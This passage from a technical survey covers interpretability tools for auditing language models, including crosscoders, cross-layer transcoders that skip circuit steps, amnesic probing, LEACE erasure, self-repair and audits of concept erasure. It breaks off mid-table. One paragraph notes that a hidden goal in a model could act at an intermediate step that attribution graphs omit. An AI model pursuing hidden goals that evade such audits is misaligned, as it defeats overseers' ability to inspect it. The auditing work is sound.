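Whether one latent should stand for several layers depends on how those layers work together. In *cross-layer superposition*, several layers compute one feature in parallel. Suppose the neurons that detect Estonia are split between the MLP blocks of layers 3 and 4. Both blocks read the same earlier information and add to the same Estonia direction. Lindsey and colleagues think this arrangement is natural when a model has more layers than the computation has steps. A single latent that reads at layer 3 and writes to both layers describes this case well.

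In a *multi-step circuit*, a later layer depends on what an earlier one computed. For example, layer 3 might respond to "Tallinn" by writing "Estonia", and layer 4 might read "Estonia" and write "member of the European Union". These are two features, and a single latent that goes straight from "Tallinn" to "member of the European Union" would leave out "Estonia".

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026), the main study of this problem, proposes a simple test to tell the two apart. Under this test, a circuit has more than one step if the earlier layer writes along a direction nearly perpendicular to the later layer's. The test is not fully conclusive, because Lindsey and colleagues found signs that MLP blocks often pass on a feature unchanged but along a new direction. In that case the second block depends on the first, but no second concept is involved.

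### Where a crosscoder latent gets its signal

A crosscoder latent with long decoder vectors at eight layers looks like a feature that persists through all eight. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, tested whether such latents really depend on all those layers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on the residual stream at eight points in the middle of four models. For latent $i$, with decoder vector $d_i^{\,\ell}$ at layer $\ell$, they define

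$$\text{norm coherence} = \frac{\sum_\ell \lVert d_i^{\,\ell}\rVert}{\max_\ell \lVert d_i^{\,\ell}\rVert}, \qquad \text{functional coherence} = \frac{\sum_\ell S_i^{\ell}}{\max_\ell S_i^{\ell}},$$

$$\text{where}\quad S_i^{\ell} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\big|z_i - z_i^{(-\ell)}\big|}{z_i + \epsilon}\right].$$

Here $z_i$ is the latent's normal activation, $z_i^{(-\ell)}$ is its activation when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer $\ell$, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. $S_i^\ell$ is the average fractional change in the activation when layer $\ell$ is zeroed out. With eight layers, both measures range from 1, when only one layer contributes, to 8, when all layers contribute equally.

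In Pythia-410M, the average norm coherence was above 7, but the average functional coherence was only about 2. A score of 2 can mean that two layers each supply half of a latent's activation, or that one layer supplies half and the other seven supply about 7% each. Either way, a latent that seems from its weights to persist across layers gets most of its activation from one or two of them.

Demou and colleagues treat this as a failure to learn features that span layers, but the decoder vectors show where a latent writes, while functional coherence shows where it reads. A crosscoder could detect Estonia from layer 5 alone and correctly add an Estonia direction at all eight layers, because the feature is present at all of them. It could also add directions at other layers for things that only tend to accompany Estonia. Long decoder vectors are therefore weak evidence of persistence, and low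 functional coherence doesn't show that the feature is missing elsewhere. An auditor still needs a probe or another detector at each layer before reporting that Estonia persists.

Demou and colleagues give two reasons for the low scores. A standard crosscoder has a separate, unlinked weight matrix for each layer, and its loss has no term that discourages a latent from relying on a single layer. Their fmxcoder changes both. It builds every weight from three small matrices, one for the latent, one for the layer and one for the coordinate of the stream, so that latents share a limited set of patterns across layers. In training, it also replaces each layer's input with zeros 5% of the time but still requires the crosscoder to reconstruct that layer. Functional coherence roughly doubled when the two changes were combined, but neither change raised it alone.

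The table compares how well latents detected categories in six text-classification tasks, as average F1.

| Model | One SAE per layer | Standard crosscoder | fmxcoder, no masking | fmxcoder, 5% masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

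Ordinary SAEs would have served an auditor better than a standard crosscoder in three of the four models. The fmxcoder outperformed both, and its reconstruction error was 25–50% lower than the standard crosscoder's. GPT-4o mini classified far more of the fmxcoder's latents as representing a meaning rather than a surface pattern such as digits or brackets. In Gemma 2 2B, it classified 3,319 of them this way, compared with 405 for the standard crosscoder.

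Masking raised functional coherence but lowered F1 in every model, so latents that draw on more layers were not better detectors. An auditor searching for a concept may prefer the version without masking and use the masked one to study persistence. These results come from one training run per version and cover only the middle layers.

### A CLT that skips a step

To find out whether a CLT describes the real computation, researchers need a network whose computation they already know. The researchers behind *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* set the weights of a small one by hand. It takes four inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$, and decides whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$, or (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

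$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1),$$

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1).$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1 + 1 - 1 = 1$ and $f = 0$. If $a$ and $b$ are equal, $e$ and $f$ are both 0. The second layer adds the four results and subtracts 1, so $i$ is 1 only if both pairs differ.

| $a, b, c, d$ | $e, f, g, h$ | Sum minus 1 | $i$ |
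|---|---|---|---|
| $+1, -1, -1, +1$ | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $+1, -1, +1, +1$ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $+1, +1, -1, -1$ | 0, 0, 0, 0 | $-1$ | 0 |

Each of the nine values has its own direction in the residual stream. The circuit has two steps, because the second layer cannot compute $i$ without $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$.

The researchers then trained a CLT and a pair of per-layer transcoders on all 16 possible inputs. Both reconstructed the output of both layers perfectly. The per-layer transcoder for the second layer read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ and was active only when the answer was true, as in the real network. The CLT had no active latents in the second layer on any input. Eight latents in its first layer produced the outputs of both layers. Four of them were each active on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote the intermediate values to the first layer and the final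 answer to the second. The other four each detected that one of the pairs was equal, and cancelled the values that should be zero.

It is easy to build a similar shortcut by hand. The latent

$$t = \mathrm{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3)$$

is 1 when the inputs are $+1, -1, +1, -1$ and 0 on the other fifteen. It can write $e = 1$ and $g = 1$ at the first layer and $i = 1$ at the second. There are twelve inputs on which at least one pair differs, so twelve latents of this kind reproduce the whole network, with never more than one active at a time. On average, 0.75 latents are active. A per-layer transcoder could use the same twelve latents for the first layer, but it would still need a second-layer latent to produce $i$, which raises the average to 1. The CLT saves exactly the latent that would have shown the second step.

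One reader of the work suggested testing the transcoders on inputs other than $+1$ and $-1$, arguing that an unfaithful account matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about new inputs. The hand-built shortcut fails this test. With the inputs $2, -1, 1, 1$, the network computes $e = 2$ and $i = 1$, but none of the latents that write to $i$ is active, so the shortcut gives 0. One of the researchers replied that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions. For example, a program that multiplies by repeated addition and one that uses long multiplication can both be correct for every pair of numbers, but a description of one would still be wrong about the other.

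### Why the penalty favours the shortcut

A shallow account of a deep computation usually needs more latents, which should discourage a CLT from taking shortcuts. But once a latent is active, letting it write to more layers costs very little. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues used joins all of a latent's decoder vectors into one long vector and charges for its length. Suppose a latent writes to $N$ layers with a vector of length 1 at each. The length of the joined vector is

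$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2 + \dots + 1^2} = \sqrt{N}.$$

If the penalty applied to each layer's vector separately, the total would be $N$, the same as for $N$ latents that each write to one layer. For nine layers, the penalty is 3 for the joined vector and 9 for the separate vectors. Adding a second layer to an existing latent raises the penalty by 0.41, while a new latent at that layer would add 1. A Top-k CLT limits only the number of active latents, so the extra vector adds no penalty.

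Ameisen and colleagues also pass the product of length and activation through a tanh function, which levels off at 1:

$$\lambda \sum_i \tanh\!\big(c\, z_i \lVert D_i \rVert\big),$$

where $\lVert D_i \rVert$ is the length of the joined vector and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. If $c\,z_i\lVert D_i\rVert$ is 2 for a latent that writes to one layer, its cost is 0.96 (leaving out $\lambda$). Adding an equally long vector at a second layer raises the cost by only 0.03, while a new latent of the same strength would cost another 0.96.

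The researchers consider separate penalties for each layer the most promising remedy, and Lindsey and colleagues had already used them for crosscoders. But with separate penalties, the two accounts would only be penalized equally, so training would still not favor the faithful one. Someone who tried this while training CLTs for Qwen 3 reported little change in how the active latents were spread over the layers. The tanh may be part of the reason. In the example above, adding up the separate lengths before applying the tanh raises the penalty for the second layer only from 0.03 to 0.04.

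Another proposal is to let each latent write only to the next few layers, for example five. This would rule out the longest jumps and reduce the compute needed for training, but a latent could still skip steps within its five layers. The limit would also split a feature that really persists through twenty layers into several latents.

### Evidence from GPT-2 and Gemma

If CLTs take the same shortcut in language models, they should have disproportionately many active latents in their early layers. The researchers trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders on GPT-2 small, with 10,000 latents per layer and similar settings. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active latents as later layers. In the per-layer transcoders, the numbers were similar at every layer, so GPT-2's activations themselves don't explain the difference.

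They also made attribution graphs for several dozen prompts in Gemma 2 2B, using existing dictionaries. With per-layer transcoders, each layer contributed about equally to the model's top prediction. With the CLT, nearly all of the contribution came from the first two layers. This comparison is weaker than the one in GPT-2 because different teams trained the two sets of dictionaries.

The theory predicts both results, but a CLT that worked perfectly would also favour early layers, because it is supposed to replace a chain of seven Copenhagen latents with one at the start of the chain. Counts of active latents can't distinguish collapsing a chain in this way from skipping a step in the computation, and the researchers call the evidence indirect.

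Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) give more indirect evidence in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. In CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the more a latent wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any single neuron in the model, with correlations between $-0.59$ and $-0.93$. In this part of their work, which they describe as preliminary, they suggest that the connections between layers are therefore unfaithful. But a feature in cross-layer superposition is by definition spread over neurons in several layers, so a faithful latent for it would not resemble a single neuron either.

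### The MIT licence

One case shows how differently the two kinds of dictionary can explain the same behaviour. The MIT licence, which comes with a lot of free software, contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" after "and/or" with near certainty. The researchers wanted to know whether the model recalls the licence word for word or also uses general knowledge of grammar.

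Per-layer transcoders revealed two groups of latents in the late layers. One group promoted all forms of "sell", including "sold" and "selling". The other was active on lists of present-tense verbs and promoted more such verbs. Together, the two groups singled out "sell". On this account, the model relies heavily on general grammar and uses memory to add a correction.

With the CLT, they found a latent that promoted forms of "sell" and another that was active on the commas in this particular list. Both connected mainly to latents in the first two layers, which identified single tokens or were active nearly all the time. They found no latent for lists of present-tense verbs. According to the CLT, then, the model has memorised the licence.

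The researchers found that the verb-list latents were active on 11 of 20 new prompts that contained such lists and on none of 20 controls. Steering the latents in the negative direction made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect in a made-up licence. These latents are therefore not specific to the MIT licence, and the model responds to their directions. But a model can respond to changes in a direction that it doesn't rely on in normal use.

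The researchers accept that the CLT could be right here: Gemma may look up the next word directly, and the steps in between may be artefacts of the per-layer transcoders. One reader also objected that the case might show only that this CLT lacked one latent, which is a fair point because retraining a dictionary with a new seed can also remove a latent. The licence may also be a poor test case, since one of the researchers mentioned that CLTs do badly on memorised text for reasons they could not explain. The toy network proves that CLTs can skip a step, but nobody has yet measured how often they do so in a language model.

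### Per-layer transcoders can mislead too

A per-layer transcoder has less freedom than a CLT, because it has to match the model again after every MLP block. It can still get the block's computation wrong. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, showed this with a single layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate:

$$y_j = |x_j| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_j) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_j).$$

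On random data, a transcoder learned the two expected latents for each coordinate. Olah then set 5% of the training inputs to the same point $p$, which has 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 in the rest. The transcoder learned an extra latent that was active on $p$ and output $p$. The layer does not treat this point specially, but the extra latent lets the transcoder reconstruct it with one active latent instead of three. Such latents appear when the training data repeat a point and the loss rewards sparsity.

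The difference appears when the input moves slightly away from $p$. Suppose the extra latent has the activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 - 2)$. At $p$ this is 1, and the output is correct. If $x_1$ drops from 1 to 0.9, the real layer lowers only the first coordinate of its output by 0.1, but the transcoder lowers all three.

An auditor could draw two wrong conclusions from a transcoder like this. The extra latent suggests that the model has memorised $p$, which could make an attempt to remove that knowledge look like a failure. The latents for the first three coordinates are no longer active on $p$, much as in absorption, so a test on $p$ alone would suggest that they are missing. The MIT licence is likely to be a repeated training example, so a latent specific to it doesn't prove that the model itself has memorised it.

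Olah's partial remedy is to compare the layer's *Jacobian*, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly, with the transcoder's. Adding a training term that penalised the difference removed the extra latent, though the latents for the three coordinates remained slightly off. Olah presents all of this as informal and preliminary. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, because superposition adds small entries to the Jacobian that don't correspond to the active features.

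Shabalin and Piotrowski measured this agreement for a per-layer transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. The cosine between the transcoder's Jacobian and the MLP block's was only about 0.3. Nearly all of the agreement came from latents that closely matched a single neuron. Without those latents, the cosine was about 0.05. In the late layers, the most active neurons alone agreed with the full MLP block at least as well as the whole transcoder did.

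This is a serious problem for anyone who uses a transcoder to explain a computation, but a smaller one for anyone who only wants to detect a concept. Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of them, the best latent activated most strongly on the phrase itself, while the best neuron did so for almost none. A latent can therefore be a good detector of a specific concept even if the model doesn't compute with it in the way the transcoder suggests.

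### What a missing intermediate latent means

Suppose an auditor gives a model the prompt "The language of the country whose capital is Tallinn is" and draws a CLT graph. The graph might run from latents for "Tallinn" and "language" directly to a latent that promotes "Estonian", with no latent for the country. In the toy network, the CLT similarly showed a direct path where the circuit had an intermediate step. The auditor can therefore report that this CLT has no active latent for Estonia on this prompt, but not that the model answers without the concept.

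The risk is greater for a hidden goal than for a country. A goal would probably influence a model at an intermediate step, such as judging which of two answers serves the goal better. The prompt and the final answer could both look harmless, and a CLT that linked them directly would leave out the step the auditor was looking for.

A graph can also omit a step for reasons unrelated to the penalty. Ameisen and colleagues hold attention patterns fixed when they calculate a graph, so it doesn't explain why the model attended to one token and not another. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph showed that the model answered "B" because a latent marked B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as the right year. In another case, they disguised a request for malware with odd spelling and capital letters. Almost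 everything the graph showed at those tokens was reconstruction error, and they could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

### Checking for a skipped step

The easiest check is to count the active latents at each layer. If a layer has few or none while its neurons are clearly active, the CLT is probably reconstructing that layer's output from earlier latents. The auditor can use this to decide where to look more closely, but can't tell from it whether anything has gone wrong, since a CLT that correctly merges a persisting feature gives the same result.

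The auditor can then search a per-layer dictionary at those layers. If it has an Estonia latent that the CLT lacks, the auditor should test that latent on new texts, as the researchers did with the verb lists. If neither dictionary has one, the finding is somewhat stronger, although both could miss the same rare concept. Training a second dictionary may be practical for a small model. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million latents for Gemma 2 2B takes about 210 hours on one H100 GPU, and that training one with 5 million latents for the 9-billion-parameter version takes about 3,800 hours. Per-layer transcoders with the same number of latents need less compute.

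The most direct check is to cut the connection between two layers, or *ablate the handoff*. Suppose an earlier block has added $a\,d$ to the stream, where $d$ is a candidate direction for Estonia from a probe or a per-layer dictionary. The auditor runs the later block on $h - a\,d$ instead of $h$, leaves the rest of the stream unchanged, and compares

$$\mathrm{MLP}(h - a\,d) \quad\text{with}\quad \mathrm{MLP}(h).$$

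The later block's output should change if that block needs what the earlier one wrote, and stay about the same if the two layers work in parallel. In the toy network, removing $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$ from the second layer's input on the first row of the table changes $i$ from 1 to 0. The trained CLT predicts no change, because its latents write $i$ without reading those values. Measuring the later block's own output also prevents any compensation by subsequent layers from hiding the effect.

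Removing a neuron from the network would be less informative, because it also removes the neuron's direct contribution to the output. An auditor with no candidate direction can only remove the earlier block's entire output from the later block's input. This shows whether the later block depends on the earlier one, but not whether it depends on the concept of Estonia.

A change in the later block's output doesn't prove that there are two concepts. The block may read "Copenhagen" and write more "Copenhagen", or write the same feature along a new direction. The auditor can check by comparing the inputs on which the two signals are active. In the toy network, at least one of the first-layer neurons is active on 12 of the 16 inputs, but $i$ is active on only four. Two signals with such different patterns are separate steps, so a dictionary with one latent for both omits a step.

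## Intervening to test use and removal

Suppose linear probes detect mentions of Estonia at every layer of GPT-2 small from 2 to 10. A plot of their accuracy by layer would look the same in three situations. An early layer may have written information that later layers use. An early layer may have written information that stays in the residual stream unused. Or several layers may each compute the information independently, so that the signal at layer 8 doesn't depend on the one at layer 3. To tell these apart, the auditor has to change the activations and measure the effect.

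1. At one layer, say layer 3, erase the concept's direction from the activations at every token position.
2. Run the rest of the model on the altered activations.
3. Train new probes for the concept at each later layer. The old ones may fail only because the direction has changed.
4. Measure how much the model's predictions change.
5. Repeat all of this with a random direction.

| Situation | New probe at layer 8 | Predictions |
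|---|---|---|
| Carried and used | Near guessing | Change more than with a random direction |
| Carried but unused | Near guessing | Change about as much as with a random direction |
| Recomputed | Still detects the concept | May hardly change until the auditor also erases the concept at later layers |

For a fair comparison with a random direction, the auditor should match the size of the change as well as the number of directions. GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 dimensions, so a random direction contains on average 1/768 of an activation's squared length, and the concept's direction may contain far more.

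If the concept reappears, later layers can obtain it without the erased direction, but they may not do so when nothing is erased. They may compute it from information that a linear eraser can't remove, such as the two bits in the XOR example.

### Information that a model carries without using

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues ran this kind of test on BERT in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They trained a linear classifier to read a grammatical property from the activations, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until no classifier did better than guessing. Then they checked how often BERT still predicted the right word. The table gives results for BERT's last layer, in percent.

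| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Word accuracy before | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Named entities | 133 | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Part of speech | 264 | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

A probe could detect where phrases start from BERT's last layer, but removing that information did not lower BERT's accuracy, so BERT was not using it there. Part of speech was just as easy to detect, and removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points. Across the six properties in the study, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing the property affected BERT's accuracy.

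The last row shows why the control is necessary. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and removing any 738 of them ruins its predictions. Elazar and colleagues conclude that grammatical relations are important for predicting words, but removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

Whether a property counts as unused also depends on the task and the layer. In those tests, BERT could see the word it had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's training, removing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. Accuracy fell more when the information was removed at some middle layers than at the last one. An auditor who reports that a model doesn't use a concept should therefore name the layer and the task.

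Elazar and colleagues also erased part-of-speech information at one layer and trained new probes at later ones. When the word was visible to the model, erasing this information at any of the first seven layers lowered later probes' accuracy by only 6–13 points. When the word was hidden, erasing it at layer 2 left later probes at 33–42% accuracy, compared with about 32% from guessing. A likely reason for the difference is that later layers can still identify a visible word and work out its part of speech from that.

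### Perfect linear erasure

Removing a probe's direction rarely removes a concept completely. Suppose the average activations for texts with and without Estonia differ by $\delta = (1, 0)$. Because the coordinates are correlated, the best probe may read along a different direction, such as $w = (0.8, -0.6)$. Projecting out $w$ leaves a difference of

$$\delta - (w\cdot\delta)\,w = (1,0) - 0.8\,(0.8,-0.6) = (0.36,\,0.48),$$

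which is 60% as long as before, so a new probe can still tell the texts apart. This is why the method used in amnesic probing needs many rounds.

*LEACE* does it in one step. Equal averages defeat every linear probe, as explained earlier, and the converse is also true: if no linear predictor can beat a constant guess, the averages must be equal. Perfect linear erasure therefore requires the averages to match and nothing more. For a yes-or-no concept, with $\mu$ the overall average activation and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix (assumed invertible), the method reduces to

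$$r(h) = h - \delta\;\frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

The fraction measures how far $h$ lies towards the positive texts, and the formula moves $h$ back along $\delta$ by that amount. The fraction averages exactly 1 higher for positive texts than for negative ones, so the two groups end up with the same average activation. Of all the linear maps (with a constant added) that achieve this, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by average squared distance.

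The choice of eraser can change an audit's conclusion. In a repeat of the part-of-speech experiment on BERT, 20 rounds of the older method removed 360 dimensions, but a probe still did better than guessing. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, and a linear probe could then do no better than guessing. Erasure did the most harm at layer 6 with the older method, but with LEACE it did little harm before layer 8 and the most at layer 11, so an auditor using the older method would have placed the model's use of part of speech five layers too early.

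### Erasing a concept at every layer

Erasing a concept at one layer is not enough if later layers can recompute it. *LEACE* therefore proposes *concept scrubbing*, which erases the concept from the input to every layer. The auditor has to fit the erasers in order, because erasing at layer 1 changes the activations at layer 2, and an eraser fitted on the unaltered model might no longer equalise the averages there. The auditor fits an eraser at the first layer, applies it, runs the altered activations through that layer, fits the next eraser on the result, and repeats this for each remaining layer.

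The researchers used this procedure to remove part of speech from several language models. The table gives the models' prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. SAL is an older erasure method that doesn't adjust for correlations between coordinates. The last column is the loss from predicting each token using only token frequencies.

| Model | Unaltered | Random directions | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency |
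|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Erasing random directions had little effect, so the researchers conclude that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part-of-speech information. They add that using SAL alone would have led them to overestimate this reliance, because it damages other information as well. LEACE may have the same problem to a smaller degree. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicted text worse than a table of token frequencies would. The predictions of a model that had lost only its grammatical categories should still reflect which words are common, so the scrubbing probably disrupted other computation too.

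Scrubbing a narrow concept like Estonia would remove only one dimension per layer and should do less harm, but the researchers did not test narrow concepts. Scrubbing also removes only linear information. The researchers suspect that no practical method can remove all the nonlinear information about a concept without damaging the rest.

### Compensation after an ablation

Even if the erased information never returns, other parts of the model can make up for its loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this *self-repair* in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output with that layer's output on a different prompt. They compared the layer's *direct effect*, which is what it adds to the score of the model's preferred next word, with its *total effect*, which is how much that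 score changes once the replacement has also affected later layers.

When a layer in the middle of the network was removed, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score. If a layer contributes 5 points to the score, removing it might therefore lower the score by only 1.5. An auditor whose threshold for reporting an effect was 2 points would conclude that the layer doesn't matter. In some cases, a later attention layer made up for the loss by contributing more than before. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred word's score, also lowered it less. This repair was only partial on average, so ablations still provide some evidence, but finding no effect from one does not show that the removed part was unused.

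Newer work suggests that part of this repair is not a reaction to damage at all. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, asked four models with 7–9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the preference for the correct verdict. The researchers varied these neurons' signal gradually instead of deleting it, and found that the contribution of a typical later component $r$ followed a straight line,

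$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the normal signal, 0 when it no longer distinguishes true from false, and $-1$ when it is reversed. A component with a negative $\gamma_r$ is a *counterweight*, which opposes the signal even in normal operation. For example, if $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$, the component contributes $-2$ normally and $+1$ when the signal is gone. If the signal itself was worth 5 points, removing it lowers the total by only 2, although the component has followed the same rule throughout.

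Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues could test, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The straight line also predicted the results at strengths they had not used to fit it. This is good evidence that some apparent repair is the release of existing opposition. It does not show that all of it is, because they chose components whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, and the line holds only within the normal range of the signal.

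*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of compensation in Pythia-410M. The researchers removed, one by one, ten attention heads that retrieve information from earlier text. As they did, backup heads contributed more, and heads that suppress copying almost stopped suppressing it. Cutting only the direct connections from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not make the backup heads contribute more, so they probably respond to the loss indirectly.

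Layers can also partly cancel what other layers add in normal operation. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what adjacent layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's, with an average cosine of about $-0.2$. When the researchers doubled one layer's contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. A probe may therefore find a direction after layer 6 that layer 7 then cancels, and erasing that direction may have no effect even though the model computed it. GPT-2 did not show this pattern, so results from it may not carry over to other models.

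An auditor who finds no effect from one erasure should therefore try several strengths and erase the concept at several layers at once. Laptev and colleagues similarly found that they often had to remove all of a latent's sources to deactivate it. The auditor can also hold later layers at their original activations to measure the direct effect, or ablate what one block passes to the next.

### Restoring an erased concept

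These tests remove a concept to see whether the model uses it. When a developer claims to have already removed a concept, the auditor can instead try to bring it back. *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents SAE-Audit, a test of this kind for diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise in many small steps. The paper tests six erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 13 concepts, including everyday objects and painters' styles.

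1. Write pairs of prompts that differ in one word, such as a cat or a dog in the same street. Keep the cases where the original model draws a cat when asked and the edited model doesn't.
2. Choose the three places in the network where the original model's activations respond most clearly to the change of word.
3. Train a Top-k SAE at each place on the original model's activations only, freeze it, and use it to encode both models. The edit can't influence the dictionary, so each latent has the same meaning in both models.
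4. Find latents whose response to "cat" has weakened, and combine their decoder directions into one direction.
5. Add this direction to the edited model's activations while it generates images of new scenes, and count how often a detector finds a cat.

For step 4, let $\mu_i$ be the average difference in latent $i$'s activation between the cat and dog prompts in the original model, $\sigma_i$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $\mu_i'$ the average difference in the edited model. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the scores are

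$$A_i = \frac{|\mu_i|}{\sigma_i}, \qquad R_i = \frac{\mu_i'}{\mu_i}\ \text{limited to between 0 and 1}.$$

$A_i$ measures how consistently the latent responds to the concept, and $R_i$ measures how much of that response remains after the edit. The audit ranks weakened latents by $A_i(1-R_i)$ and persisting ones by $A_iR_i$. If a latent's average difference falls from 4 to 1, and its original standard deviation was 2, then $A_i = 2$ and $R_i = 0.25$. The latent then scores 1.5 as a weakened latent and 0.5 as a persisting one.

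The audit takes the ten most weakened latents at each place. Apart from a rescaling of the coordinates, it changes the edited model's activations to

$$h' = h + \alpha\sum_i \mu_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's decoder direction and $\alpha$ is a strength chosen on separate scenes. The control gives the same values of $\mu_i$, in shuffled order, to an equal number of other latents. A concept counts as restored if the success rate is at least 20 percentage points above the control's and the detector's scores are also significantly higher.

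The table gives the percentage of test images in which the detector found the concept, with the result for random latents after the slash. A dash means too few cases passed the first step.

| Concept | ESD-x | ESD-u | UCE | SPEED | MACE | SDErasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 74 / 0 | 10 / 0 | 76 / 0 | 72 / 3 | 62 / 0 | 81 / 6 |
| Bicycle | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | – | 100 / 0 | 81 / 44 |
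| Fire hydrant | 69 / 0 | 18 / 0 | 92 / 4 | 100 / 9 | 56 / 0 | 69 / 3 |
| Seurat's style | 94 / 0 | 55 / 0 | 78 / 0 | – | 91 / 0 | 81 / 14 |
| Monet's style | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

Cats reappeared after five of the six methods, and bicycles after all five that could be tested, but Monet's style never reappeared. Directions built from latents that persisted were almost never more effective than those built from latents that weakened.

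These success rates are probably too high. The researchers ran each audit with two rules for choosing places in the network, and the table shows the better result. They had also seen results on some test scenes while designing the method, and they call the comparison exploratory. When they fixed everything in advance and generated new cat images after UCE erasure, the detector found cats in 7 of 48 (15%), which is below their threshold for restoration, compared with 0 of 48 for random latents. The detector can also count fragments as successes, such as cat fur without a cat, and some restored bicycles were repeated frames that replaced the person in the prompt. In a small sample of cat images, human raters found a recognisable cat in the requested scene in 10 of 20, compared with 1 of 20 for random latents.

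### What a restored concept proves

Shi and colleagues caution that successful restoration does not prove that the edited model retained the concept. The injected direction comes from the original model, so it supplies information about cats, and it can produce the concept even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Five of the six methods changed only the part of the network through which the text prompt influences the image, and the injection may bypass that part. The rest of the network might still be able to draw a cat when given the right vector, or the vector itself might supply much of the cat's appearance. Random latents can't distinguish these explanations because they supply no information about cats. A better control would inject the same direction into a model trained without images of cats, but the study has no such model.

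A failure to restore the concept is also evidence only about the directions, places and strengths tested. Monet's brushwork returned when the researchers instead used the average difference between the activations for the two prompts as the direction, without selecting latents. Monet was also a difficult test, since the detector recognised the style in only 47% of the original model's images. In another comparison on cats, a different rule for choosing latents restored cats in 21 of 48 images, while the audit's rule restored them in 8. An auditor who had tried only one rule might have reported successful removal.

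### An audit with a model that never learned the facts

*Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) audited language models with the control that SAE-Audit lacks. Kaleem taught GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B the birthplaces of 108 invented people, then applied several *unlearning* methods, which train a model further to make it forget, to 48 of them. He compared the results with two kinds of reference model. One kind was trained from the same starting point without those 48 people, so it never learned the facts. The other unlearned them with its lower layers frozen, so the facts were certain to remain in those layers even though the model no longer gave the answers.

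A useful test of removal has to distinguish a model that has unlearned something from one that was never taught it. Questions about birthplaces could not, with an AUROC of 0.52–0.55, where 0.5 means that the test can't tell the models apart. Kaleem then applied three internal tests: linear probes, the *logit lens* (which applies the model's final step to activations from earlier layers), and relearning. In relearning, he retrained each model on half of the forgotten people and tested it on the other half. The table gives AUROC against the never-taught model for Qwen3. NPO trains the model away from the forgotten answers, and RMU pushes its activations on them in a random direction.

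| Test | Facts hidden above frozen layers | After NPO | After RMU |
|---|---|---|---|
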